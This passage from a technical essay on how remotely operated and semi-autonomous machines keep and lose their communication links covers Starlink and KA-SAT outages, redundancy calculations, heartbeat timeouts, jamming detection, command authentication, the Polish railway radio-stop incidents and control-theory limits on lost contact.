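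Repairs took far longer than the attack. A factory reset could restore a modem, but Viasat often found it quicker to send a new one, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. Enercon had reconnected just over 95 percent of the affected turbines by 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that some wind farms reconnected by switching to a mobile network instead. Enercon, which had no part in the war but shared a supplier with people who did, regarded itself as collateral damage.

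### The Starlink outages of 2025

Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so losing one hardly matters, but they all depend on the same core network. On the evening of 24 July 2025, Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours. A SpaceX vice president, Michael Nicolls, attributed this to a failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network", according to the Kyiv Independent. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service was down "across the entire front". His crews flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance.

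The outage also showed that command depended on the internet. Oleksandr Dmitriev founded OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers the video of thousands of drone crews in one place. He told Reuters that relying on cloud services to command units was a "huge risk", and that without the internet the ability to fight was "practically gone". He wanted local systems that keep working without the internet. Even a pilot with a working radio may have to wait if the commander watches the video through a distant server.

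During a US Navy test in August 2025, another global Starlink outage left two dozen robot boats drifting off the California coast for almost an hour while their operators could not reach them, as Jeans reported from internal Navy documents in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026). RBC-Ukraine dates a large Starlink disruption that month to 18 August. Starlink failed again on 15 September. Brovdi reported it down along the whole front at 07:28 and gradually returning at 08:02, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink satellite network gradually resumes operation* (2025).

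The Navy had already run into a less obvious problem in April 2025, when it tested several boats and flying drones together. Starlink was up, but it struggled with the amount of data needed to control them all. In a safety report quoted by Jeans, the Navy noted "limitations under multiple-vehicle load" and also faulted Silvus radios and a Viasat network system. A link that works for one boat in a trial may therefore fail for a fleet.

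Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Jeans that Starlink's vulnerabilities are worth accepting because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. Those are good reasons to use Starlink but not to rely on it alone, and the boats off California apparently had no other link that worked.

### When the provider decides

A provider can also cut a link on purpose, which helped Ukraine in early 2026. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian forces had begun guiding drones through Starlink on a large scale in December 2025. On 26 January, one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours. By 31 January, a speed limit blocked terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, according to the investigative outlet The Insider. Ukraine then introduced a whitelist of approved terminals. The government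 compiles the list, and SpaceX blocks every terminal in Ukraine that isn't on it.

Accounts of when the block began range from 1 February, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, to 5 February, according to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw. SpaceX may have introduced it in stages. OSW found that the block worsened Russian communications, and the Institute for the Study of War found that it weakened Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply lines. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) also cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who reported fewer Russian assaults in some areas. This claim is weaker because it comes from one side in the war and many things affect the number of assaults.

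The block acted as a control attack on Russian drone crews, but it did not hold completely. A whitelist identifies the terminal but not the person using it, and Khimich reports that a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals.

In October 2026 Ukraine's drones came under a similar limit. They use Starshield, SpaceX's military counterpart to Starlink, which had exempted them from the speed limit at the start of the year. *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (Meduza, 2026) reports that they began losing their connections above 160 km/h on 14 October and above 60 to 80 km/h a day later, before the threshold rose again. Several operations failed. Full service returned on 24 October, but the 160 km/h cap was back by 12 November, according to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026). *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports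 that some of Ukraine's most-used drones, including interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones, could then fly at only half their earlier speed.

Who made the decision is still in dispute. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). The White House cited a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Musk first pointed to the US government and later wrote "We simply enforced our terms", according to Zoria's *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (2026). In November, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue. A malfunction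 is hard to believe, because a fault would be unlikely to recur a month later at the same round figure of 100 miles per hour. The evidence points to a decision but doesn't clearly show who made it.

A speed cap is also hard to find by testing, because a terminal connects normally on a workbench or a slow drone. The link fails only once the aircraft reaches the speed its mission requires.

Ukraine had some warning of this risk. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink earlier in the war, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake territory. RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) summarises the report, which quotes an analyst explaining that sea drone operators need the link to steer the drones and see what they are about to hit. By 1 December 2026, Ukraine was working around the limits and its NATO allies wanted their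 own satellite networks, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026) in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*. A country with its own network doesn't depend on a foreign owner to keep it running, but the network's core software can still fail and attackers can still break into it.

### The arithmetic of two channels

The obvious remedy is a second channel. If two channels are each down 1 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down at once 1 percent of 1 percent of the time, or 0.01 percent. Over a year, that cuts the time without contact from 88 hours to 53 minutes.

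Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's downtime comes from events that stop both. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. If *p* is the fraction of time each channel is down and *β* is the shared part of that downtime, then approximately:

**time with both channels down = βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

The shared events take out both channels 0.1 percent of the time. Each channel is also down for unrelated reasons another 0.9 percent of the time, and these outages overlap by chance about 0.008 percent of the time (0.9 percent of 0.9 percent). In total, the operator is out of contact about 0.11 percent of the time. That is nine and a half hours a year, about eleven times the 53 minutes expected if all the failures were independent.

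Adding a third channel hardly helps if the same events stop it too. Outages that overlap by chance almost disappear, but the shared 0.1 percent remains, so the total time without a link falls only from nine and a half hours a year to a little under nine. Keeping two channels and cutting their shared downtime from 0.1 to 0.01 percent reduces the total to less than two hours. Money for resilience is therefore usually better spent on making two channels more different than on buying another similar one.

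The figure of a tenth is invented, and the real one is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. Two channels can run for years and appear independent before they fail together.

### What makes two channels different

Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, separate redundancy, which means having more than one way to do a job, from diversity, which means that those ways are of different kinds. Only diversity protects against shared weaknesses. Two channels can look different on the outside and still have a good deal in common:

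| Channels should differ in | Otherwise one event can stop both |
|---|---|
| Medium | A jammer covers two radios that use neighbouring frequencies |
| Supplier | A company suspends the customer's account, and with it every terminal |
| Route | Satellite and mobile traffic pass through the same cable or data centre |
| Power | The battery or generator that feeds both radios runs out |
| Software | A faulty update reaches both modems, or the one login server crashes |
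| Keys | Someone steals or cancels the only set of credentials |

Starshield has heavier encryption than Starlink, but SpaceX runs both, so keeping one as a backup for the other gives a unit little protection if SpaceX or the US government decides to cut service. Two mobile networks can also share a point of failure, because their operators may put antennas on the same mast. A mast in a remote area may connect to the rest of the network by satellite. The buyer has to trace both routes from end to end, and suppliers don't always know the whole route.

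A shortage of capacity is another shared cause of failure, and it's easy to miss because it appears only during an emergency. When a main network fails, all its customers turn to their backups at once, and a backup that worked well when tested with one customer may not have room for them all.

Using several different channels has drawbacks. Another radio adds weight and drains the battery, and the owner has to pay for a second service and train people to use it. Every channel that can carry orders also gives a hijacker another way in. The backup may be too slow for video, which would make it useless to a pilot flying by hand. It also helps only if the machine detects the loss and switches over in time.

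### How aviation specifies a link

Civil aviation has a more precise way to describe a link than "down 1 percent of the time." The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, developed it for messages between pilots and air traffic controllers. The version for remotely piloted aircraft is called required link performance. It starts from a complete exchange, such as an order to turn and the confirmation that the aircraft is turning, and sets a value for each of four properties.

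Transaction time is the longest an exchange may take before the person who started it must switch to another procedure. Continuity is the probability that an exchange, once started on a working link, finishes within that time. Availability is the probability that the link is working when someone needs to start an exchange. For integrity, the specification limits how often errors may occur unnoticed, such as an order to climb to 300 metres that arrives as 800.

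A link can have one of these properties and lack another. In the Navy's tests of April 2025, Starlink was available but overloaded, a condition in which orders can be sent but arrive too late. A monitor that checked only whether the link was up would have detected no fault. The right values also depend on the task. One standard for flights over the ocean requires 99.9 percent of exchanges to finish within 240 seconds. That is fast enough for airliners many kilometres apart, but a pilot steering a drone between two bridge girders needs an answer in a fraction of a second.

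Even a good availability specification gives only an average, which doesn't show how outages are distributed. An availability of 99.9 percent may mean 86 seconds of downtime every day or a single outage of almost nine hours once a year. The three global Starlink outages of July, August and September 2025 lasted roughly four and a half hours in total, about 0.05 percent of the year. Counting only those outages, Starlink would have comfortably met a 99.9 percent target for the year, even though it failed across the entire Ukrainian front that year.

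Average availability is even less informative when an adversary chooses the moment to attack. Cutting a link for ten minutes a year lowers its availability by only 0.002 percentage points, but those ten minutes may fall on the morning of an invasion, as the KA-SAT attack did. The calculation for two channels also fails, because multiplying 1 percent by 1 percent assumes that the channels fail independently, and an attacker who can reach both will cut them at the same time.

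A planner can learn more by examining the parts one by one than by estimating percentages. For each part, such as the satellite provider, the login server or the generator, the planner checks which orders would still get through if it were lost and how long the machine could manage without the others. This produces a list of the parts whose loss would stop everything, with some idea of how hard each would be to attack. Neither this nor any other sound method can give a probability, because that depends on what the attacker wants.

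### Spreading the risk over a fleet

Extra machines can also provide redundancy. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, a July 2026 study by Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, assumes that jamming has cut all the links. A fleet of drones has to photograph an entire area without communicating with each other or their base. The mission succeeds if the drones that return bring back pictures of every part of the area.

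The map is an artificial grid in which each square has its own probability that a drone crossing it will be destroyed or disabled. An algorithm found that nine viewing points were enough to see the whole area, and the study then compared three ways of sending drones to them.

The quickest plan divides the points among the drones. With three drones, the individual chances of returning were 73, 96 and 97 percent. All three must return because each carries a part of the map that the others lack. The chance that they all do is the product of these figures, 68 percent. Adding drones lowers this chance because more of them must return. With seven, it is 64 percent.

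In the overlapping plan, every drone visits all nine points, but in a different order. Each trip is longer and more dangerous, so each drone has only about a 71 percent chance of returning. But only one drone needs to return, and the chance that at least one of three does is 97.6 percent. With four drones, it is 99.3 percent.

The third plan starts like the quickest one, then sends the surviving drones back out to cover what the lost ones missed. In 10,000 simulated missions, it succeeded 98.0 percent of the time with three drones and 99.3 percent with four. Replanning this way was about as successful as the overlapping plan and lost fewer drones. When Gaiewski and colleagues made small random changes to the risks on the map, to simulate a planner with imperfect information, the overlapping plan needed five or six drones instead of four to reach 99 percent. It lost an average of about two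 drones per mission, while replanning with the same number of drones lost fewer than one.

All of these numbers assume that the drones fail independently. The study justifies this by giving them different routes, but the routes are not very different. The drones always take the same path between any two points, and the second-best route is the best one flown backwards. If a tenth of the losses had a shared cause, such as a storm or a defender who has worked out the paths, the three overlapping drones would succeed about 95 percent of the time instead of 97.6. Adding more drones could not raise the figure above about 97 percent, so the 99 percent target would be out of reach.

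Replanning also assumes that drones can go straight back out along routes where others have just disappeared, and that those routes are no more dangerous than before. Gaiewski and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary may notice the pattern, and that recharging and reprogramming take time. As a cheaper compromise, they suggest sending several drones only to the riskiest points. This would make a large difference on their map, where nearly all the danger comes from a single viewing point. Every path to or from that point carries a 13 or 14 percent chance of losing the drone, compared with 2 percent or less for any other path.

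## How can a machine tell that contact is lost, and how long can it do without?

A backup channel helps only if the machine's software detects that the main one has failed. Silence could mean that a jammer is blocking the signal or that the operator has no orders to send. Designers therefore make the control station send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that shows the link is working. The onboard software restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer runs out, the software treats contact as lost and starts the routine its designers chose for that case.

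### Choosing the timeout

Radio links lose a few messages even without interference, so one missed heartbeat is weak evidence that contact is lost. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and the link loses 10 percent of them at random. If the software declares contact lost after three misses in a row, a false alarm occurs whenever three losses follow an arrival. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0009, per heartbeat, or about one false alarm every 18 minutes on average. With a limit of six misses, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.1⁶, and false alarms come about 13 days apart.

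With the longer limit, a machine travels farther before it reacts to a lost link. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it covers 60 m during three missed heartbeats and 120 m during six. A remotely driven truck that needs another 50 m to brake stops 110 m or 170 m after its last contact. Neither limit is short enough on a road where the driver can count on only 100 m of clear space.

Sending heartbeats more often allows a shorter timeout, but the timeout must still be longer than the ordinary gaps in contact on the route. At ten heartbeats a second, ten misses in a row take one second, in which the truck travels 20 m. Random loss would cause a false alarm only about once in 35 years if losing one heartbeat made losing the next no more likely. But a truck that passes behind a building loses every heartbeat until it comes out, and if that takes a second and a half, the alarm goes off at every pass. An engineer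 can find out how long the gaps are only by driving the route with a recorder.

The loss rate matters just as much. If it doubles to 20 percent, the six-miss limit gives a false alarm every five and a half hours instead of every 13 days. A limit that worked well in testing may give too many false alarms in a busier part of town, and operators tend to switch off alarms that are often false.

A heartbeat should start in the program the operator is using and end in the software that carries out the orders. If the radio inside the controller generates it instead, the heartbeat continues after the operator's tablet has crashed. The heartbeat can also carry the number of the last status message the station received from the machine. If that number stops rising, the onboard software can tell that the return channel is down, even if commands still arrive on schedule.

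### Why an attacker's losses are different

These calculations treat losses as random, but an attacker can choose when they happen. If the link again loses 10 percent of its heartbeats, but in a single six-second gap every minute, the six-miss limit triggers an alarm every minute. An attacker could use these alarms to make the machine start its lost-link routine, which might, for instance, make it turn back.

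Interference that blocks five heartbeats and lets the sixth through is harder to notice, because the timer never runs out and the software treats the link as healthy while five out of six orders are lost. A second test over a longer period catches this, for example by requiring at least 40 of the last 60 heartbeats to arrive. At 10 percent random loss, about 54 arrive, and the number would almost never fall below 40 by chance, while the attacker's pattern lets only ten through.

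A patient attacker can stay just inside whatever limits the designer sets. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of attacks and faults in computer-controlled machinery, notes that deliberate faults are often precise and intermittent, so purely statistical detectors have trouble telling them from ordinary disturbances. But the cause may not matter much, because the machine needs to detect whether it is getting enough direction for its present task, and it can measure that without identifying the cause.

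A simple timer can't detect messages that arrive late but at regular intervals. An attacker who controls a relay can hold every message for four seconds and then pass it on. After an initial gap, heartbeats keep arriving once a second. Meanwhile, the operator steers by a picture that is four seconds old, and it is older still by the time the resulting orders reach the machine. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, 2004) treats a significant delay as a loss, because data has to arrive in time to be useful. The software can detect the delay by sending the station a random number and timing the reply. The two clocks don't have to agree, and an attacker can't prepare the reply in advance.

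### Detecting the jammer itself

A machine can also check for interference instead of waiting for messages to go missing. Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) tested this at Texas A&M University in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming via Spectral Perception*, using a small wheeled laboratory robot that received its speed commands over Wi-Fi. The robot drove two one-minute laps of a square with one-metre sides. Eight seconds into the first lap, a transmitter a few metres away jammed its channel for five seconds.

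A separate receiver on the robot measured five properties of the surrounding radio signals, such as how much of the channel was busy. The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the robot treated a signal that crossed a fixed threshold as jamming, then disconnected from the jammed network and joined another on a different band. The second reconnected in the same way but detected jamming with a classifier trained on recordings of normal and jammed traffic. The third used the classifier and kept two Wi-Fi radios connected at all times, so the robot only had to redirect its traffic.

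| Arrangement | Average time to recover after declaring jamming |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, one radio | 6.0 s |
| Trained classifier, one radio | 2.5 s |
| Trained classifier, two connected radios | 0.14 s |

The classifier saved time mainly by avoiding false triggers. Keeping the spare link connected removed most of the remaining delay, because the robot no longer had to leave one network, find the other and log in. Across 15 runs, the robot's typical distance from its proper path was 2.84 cm with the classifier and one radio and 0.60 cm with two radios, a reduction of 79 percent. At 20 m/s, a vehicle would travel 51 m in the 2.5 seconds and less than 3 m in the 0.14 seconds.

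These times understate how long the link was silent, because Barajas and colleagues started the clock when the software declared jamming, not when the jamming began. The fixed-threshold detector took about 0.6 seconds to declare it. The classifier had to give three positive results in a row, which, like a three-miss heartbeat limit, reduces false alarms but delays the response. The slowest arrangement also took longer to reconnect than the jamming lasted, so a robot that just waited might have done as well. Barajas and colleagues also overstate the consistency of the winning design. They claim that its worst lap, at 0.88 cm, beat its rival's best, but the rival's best was better, at 0.70 cm.

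The experiment's larger limitation is that the jammer sent one steady tone on one band and never followed the robot to the other. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer that does follow can defeat this kind of switching, and they plan to test one. Both networks also came from a single router, so the experiment provides no evidence about the shared failures that disable most backups. It does show that a spare link should already be logged in when the main one fails. This is easy to arrange but requires a second radio and some battery power.

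A jamming detector can't replace the heartbeat, because it hears nothing unusual when a server crashes or someone cuts a cable.

### Orders the operator never sent

The machine has to verify who sent each message as well as check that messages are arriving. Otherwise, an attacker who blocks the operator and forges the heartbeat signal can keep the machine from ever detecting that contact is lost.

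The usual protection is message authentication. The control station and the machine share a secret key, a long random number. For every message, the station's software calculates a short tag from the message and the key, and sends the tag with the message. The machine's software repeats the calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. Changing even one bit of the message changes the tag, and nobody without the key can work out the new one. With a 64-bit tag, a blind guess succeeds once in about 18 billion billion attempts. Encryption is a separate measure that keeps an eavesdropper from reading the message but doesn't by itself prove who sent it.

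An attacker can record a genuine order with its valid tag and send it again later. To prevent such replays, the station numbers its messages, and the machine rejects any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. The machine must keep that number through a restart, or every old recording becomes usable again. Numbering doesn't stop an attacker who blocks an order and delivers it half a minute later, before the operator has sent anything newer. The machine may then accept "turn right" at the wrong street, because the tag and number are still valid. An expiry time in the message prevents this, but only if the station's and machine's clocks agree. If the machine gets its time from satellite navigation, an attack on navigation can make it reject genuine orders.

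In their review of threats to drones, *Cyber-electronic warfare threats to UAS*, Donev and Bogatinov (2026) list forged commands and the replay of old data among the main dangers to the command channel. They note that widely used drone software already offers message signing, but that it is hard to implement where equipment comes from many makers. An attacker needs only one unprotected relay. The signature should therefore stay with the order all the way from the operator's program to the machine, so that a relay can pass the order on but can't alter it.

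Authentication also reduces the margin against jamming. Adding a 64-bit authentication tag to a 16-bit order makes it five times as long. If the longer message has to fit into the same time and bandwidth, the gain from spreading falls by a factor of five, or 7 dB. Real messages carry other data as well, so the proportional increase in length is usually smaller, but it is largest for the very short emergency orders that would otherwise be the hardest to jam.

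Most of the practical trouble comes from managing the keys. If a whole fleet shares one key, anyone who captures a drone and extracts it can forge orders to all the others. If every drone has its own, someone has to load hundreds of keys, get the right ones to each new operator at handover, and cancel any that an enemy may hold. Digital signatures ease this because each machine stores only a public key, which lets it check orders but not create them, but they require longer messages and more computing.

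Operators can also lose control of their own machines through key management. An expired or mistakenly cancelled key locks them out as completely as a jammer does, and an attacker who gains access to the server that issues the keys can lock them out deliberately.

### The stop order and the Polish railways

The drawback of strict authentication is clearest with the order to stop. If anyone can send it, someone will do so for fun or as sabotage. Requiring a key guards against this, but the order may then fail in an emergency because the key has expired, a clock has reset, or the person who sees the danger has no key.

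Polish railways had chosen to keep their radio-stop signal open. It triggers the emergency brakes of trains that receive it, and in 2023 it carried no authentication. On the night of 25 to 26 August, someone transmitted it without permission in the north-western province of West Pomerania and delayed more than 20 train services, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). More cases followed that weekend elsewhere in the country, some accompanied by the Russian anthem on the railway's radio channels. On Sunday, police in Białystok arrested two men, one a serving police officer, and prosecutors charged them over three such signals. On Tuesday, after the arrests, forged signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*.

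The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks rather than cyberattacks, since nobody had broken into anything. A deputy interior minister saw them as an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. In TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages*, the spokesman for the security services said that the incidents might be coordinated but that there were no grounds at that stage to blame a foreign state. The disagreement makes little difference to someone designing a stop signal, because the receivers couldn't distinguish a dispatcher from a prankster or a saboteur.

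The attack was spoofing, but it had the effect of a control attack, because for some minutes nobody entitled to direct the trains could keep them moving. The trains had drivers on board, so they weren't semi-autonomous systems.

Whether this was dangerous depends on where a train stops. The rail operator said that passengers were never at risk. Its head, Ireneusz Merchel, explained in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and the driver immediately check whether a signal was genuine, and that trains move on within minutes if it wasn't. In a later case, ABW (2025), Poland's Internal Security Agency, announced the arrest of a man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, and wrote that he had created a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. The two assessments concern different incidents,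 but a stop that is harmless on open track may be dangerous on a bridge, or when it happens every week.

Repairs have been slow. In January 2025, Malepszak (2025), a deputy infrastructure minister, told parliament that a new digital radio system would let the railway encode the stop signal, but that he couldn't give a completion date because the operator and its contractor were in mediation. A month later his ministry, Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), reported that the operator had bought 500 radio sets that could protect the existing signal and planned to study a version harder to imitate. In 2026 the digital network on the country's Central Railway Line was still awaiting tests, set for August, according to Railway Supply's *Poland nears GSM-R completion on Central Railway Line*.

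Part of the reason is that a railway can't change its stop signal one train at a time. A locomotive with an old radio wouldn't respond to a new, encoded signal, and one that accepts both kinds could still be stopped by a forged signal. When Merchel spoke, train companies still had 42 percent of their devices to replace. Digital radio also has its own risks. On 23 June 2026, a failure of the digital radio system stopped trains across Germany for about two hours, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026).

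A designer can ease the dilemma by treating orders differently according to the harm a forgery would do. Orders to start, speed up, change a route or release a weapon should always need full authentication. If stopping is safe, an order to stop can pass a weaker test, such as a key that many people hold and that can only be used to stop machines. The stop should affect only machines nearby, and the system should record who used which key. Verification then comes after the stop, as on the Polish railways, except that the order to move again needs a strong key. This works for a delivery robot on a pavement, but not for an aircraft, which has no safe way to stop in mid-air. A forged order to land immediately can put a drone in a river.

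### How much silence a control loop can bear

A control loop repeatedly measures a system and corrects its errors. When the link forms part of the loop, errors go uncorrected while contact is lost. Control theorists have worked out how much lost contact a loop can survive, which depends on whether errors grow by themselves. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the middle without help, but a broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans. Engineers call a system like the broom unstable.

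If an unstable machine's uncorrected error grows by a quarter at every step, a deviation of 1 m becomes 1.25 m after one step, 1.56 m after two, and more than 9 m after ten.

The data-rate theorem gives the least information that can keep such a system under control. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, state it as follows and credit it to Nair and Evans:

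**R > sum of log₂|λ| over all λ with |λ| ≥ 1**

R is the number of bits the channel delivers per step. Each λ (an eigenvalue) is the factor by which one independent component of the error grows or shrinks in a step. Components that shrink by themselves need no bits. The example has one component, with λ = 1.25, which needs log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32, bits per step. One yes-or-no answer every three steps is enough, because the uncertainty about the machine's position grows by a factor of 1.25³, or about 1.95, in that time and the answer halves it.

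That is so little that bandwidth rarely limits a machine's ability to stay upright. But the theorem assumes a channel that delivers every bit on time and a controller that uses each one perfectly. It also assumes a linear system, in which doubling the error doubles the rate at which it grows. For nonlinear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports the same formula for holding the machine near one point, but describes keeping it under control from any starting position as a fundamentally different problem. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) extends the theorem to links whose capacity varies, which is closer to conditions under jamming.

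Sinopoli and colleagues asked instead how many messages may go missing. In their model, each measurement either arrives whole, with probability p, or not at all. Between arrivals, the controller estimates the machine's state from the last data it had. They proved that there is a critical probability. Above it, the average squared error of the estimate stays within a limit, and below it the average can grow without end. The critical value is at least

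**1 − 1/α²**

where α is the largest growth factor in the system. For some systems, including those with a single unstable component, it is exactly this.

With probability 1 − p, a measurement is missed and the squared error is multiplied by α². The average squared error therefore stays bounded only if (1 − p) × α² is less than 1. With α = 1.25, the critical arrival rate is 1 − 1/1.5625, or 0.36, so the loop can miss almost 64 percent of its measurements. When Sinopoli and colleagues simulated this case, the error grew dramatically at an arrival rate of 0.3 but not at 0.4. In general, they could only bound the critical value. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, later computed it for a much wider class of systems.

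The result covers lost measurements, which for a remote operator travel on the return channel, but not lost commands. It also describes an average over random losses, whereas an attacker can choose when to block the channel. If half of all measurements are lost at random, which is well within the limit, a run of 20 losses occurs about once in two million steps, or every 58 hours at ten steps a second. An attacker can block 20 in a row, let 20 through and start again. The loss rate is the same, but during each blocked run an error of 10 cm grows by a factor of 1.25²⁰, to almost 9 m. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) extended the theory to bursts of losses, but still assumed that the bursts follow fixed probabilities.

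De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, dropped the probabilities, because an intelligent attacker has no reason to follow them. They limited only the share of time for which the attacker can block communication. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, added a limit on how often the interruptions begin. The loop stays stable if

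**Δ/τ + 1/T < ω₁ ÷ (ω₁ + ω₂)**

Here 1/T is the share of time the attacker blocks the link, averaged over a long period, and τ is the average time between the start of one interruption and the start of the next. Δ is the longest the machine waits between attempts to get through while the link is blocked. On the right, ω₁ is the rate at which errors shrink while the link works, and ω₂ is an upper limit on the rate at which they grow while it doesn't. The frequency of interruptions matters because the machine can't detect that one has ended until its next attempt, so each interruption can keep it out of contact for up to Δ longer than the interruption itself.

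Suppose errors can grow four times as fast in silence as they shrink in contact. The right-hand side is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. An attacker blocks the link for a tenth of the time in every case below:

| Interruptions | Machine retries every | Δ/τ + 1/T | Guaranteed stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s long, every 10 s | 0.5 s | 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.1 s long, every 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | No |
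| 0.1 s long, every 1 s | 0.05 s | 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 | Yes |

Splitting the same amount of jamming into short bursts removes the guarantee, and retrying more often restores it. A designer can easily change the retry interval in software, but the extra transmissions drain the battery and make the machine easier to find.

Meeting this condition guarantees that a loop is safe, but a loop that fails it may be safe too. In one worked example, De Persis and Tesi calculated that the loop could tolerate communication failures about 3 percent of the time, a bound they call conservative, but in their simulation it coped with 42 percent. Designing for 42 percent would be a mistake, because the simulated interruptions were random and an adversary would choose worse ones.

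### Machines that balance themselves

All three results apply to systems that become unstable without the link. A drone with four rotors is also unstable and would tip over almost at once without constant correction. But its onboard sensors, computer and motors make hundreds of corrections a second without any radio, so losing contact with the operator doesn't interrupt them.

The operator therefore steers a machine that already stays upright. If the drone also holds its position by satellite navigation, its errors don't grow without contact, so the minimum data rate in the data-rate theorem is zero and there is no critical arrival rate. If it loses navigation as well, it drifts with the wind. This is much less severe than falling over, because the drift adds up instead of multiplying, but the drone will eventually reach the bridge girder. The theory still applies to a machine that depends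 on the link for balance or fast manoeuvring, but the practical advice is to avoid building one, because moving the fast control loop on board helps more than any radio could.

A drone that stabilises its own flight still needs an operator to make decisions. The equations describe the machine's own speed, tilt and position, but not whether the van below is the one the commander approved, or whether the police officer has waved the taxi through. A drone can hover steadily for 20 minutes while it waits for an answer about the van, but the van may drive off long before the battery runs out, making the answer less useful.

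The task then determines how long the machine can go without contact. The taxi can wait far longer in a parking bay than at the exit of a fire station. The engineer's camera drone can wait until it has just enough battery left to get home. A single timeout can't suit all of a machine's tasks, so the software can use a short one for steering and a longer one for each kind of decision, which starts when the question arises.

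## What should a machine do when contact is lost?

When the timer runs out, the onboard software starts the machine's lost-link behaviour, which its designers chose before anyone knew where the machine would be or why contact would fail. The six basic options are for the machine to hold its position, return to a starting point, land or stop, continue a plan that a person has approved, try to regain contact, or disable itself. A behaviour that is safe in one place can cause an accident in another, and an adversary who knows which one the machine will use may cut the link just to trigger it.

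### The six behaviours

A machine that loses contact can hold its position and wait for the link to return. A drone with rotors hovers, a fixed-wing aircraft circles, and a boat runs its engines against the current. This suits short interruptions, because the operator can resume the task where it stopped. The machine needs to know its position, or it will drift, and it needs spare energy. A drone with 20 minutes of battery left and an eight-minute flight home can hover for 12 minutes at most, and for less if it keeps a reserve. An adversary can target the machine while it stays in place, or keep jamming until a low battery forces it to do something else.

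Camera drones usually return to their takeoff point by default when contact is lost. The drone typically climbs to a preset height to clear trees and buildings, flies straight back, and lands. It needs a correct position, a clear path and enough energy for the return, which may take more than the flight out. At an airspeed of 15 m/s, a drone covers 6 km in five minutes with a 5 m/s wind behind it but needs ten minutes to come back against it. If the return point is next to the operator, anyone watching the drone can find the operator by following it. A short burst of jamming is also enough to send the drone home without its pictures, and if this works every time, the jammer can keep drones out of the area without damaging any.

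Landing or stopping removes the danger of a moving machine with nobody in charge. A slow delivery robot on a wide pavement can stop almost anywhere, but a drone needs a flat, empty surface and a camera or map to find one, and a car needs a place out of the traffic. Whoever cuts the link has some influence over where the machine stops. They may be waiting there to take it apart or extract its cryptographic keys, or they may leave it blocking the road.

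Continuing the plan works well if a person has checked all of it and nothing in it needs another decision. A drone photographing an empty field can finish its route with little risk, and if air traffic controllers already have the route, they can more easily keep other aircraft away. The machine needs working navigation, and sensors that can detect what the planner didn't foresee. But the operator can't call it back. An adversary who has watched the route before can wait beside it, or cut the link and then change something the plan depends on.

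To regain contact, a machine can try its other channels, climb for a clearer line to the operator, or return to the last place where the link worked. These are sensible first steps if a hill blocked the signal, since they take little effort and often work. They help less against jamming. An aircraft that climbs may also have a clearer line to the jammer, and its repeated transmissions help an enemy locate it. The machine must also authenticate any station that replies, since it could be the attacker's.

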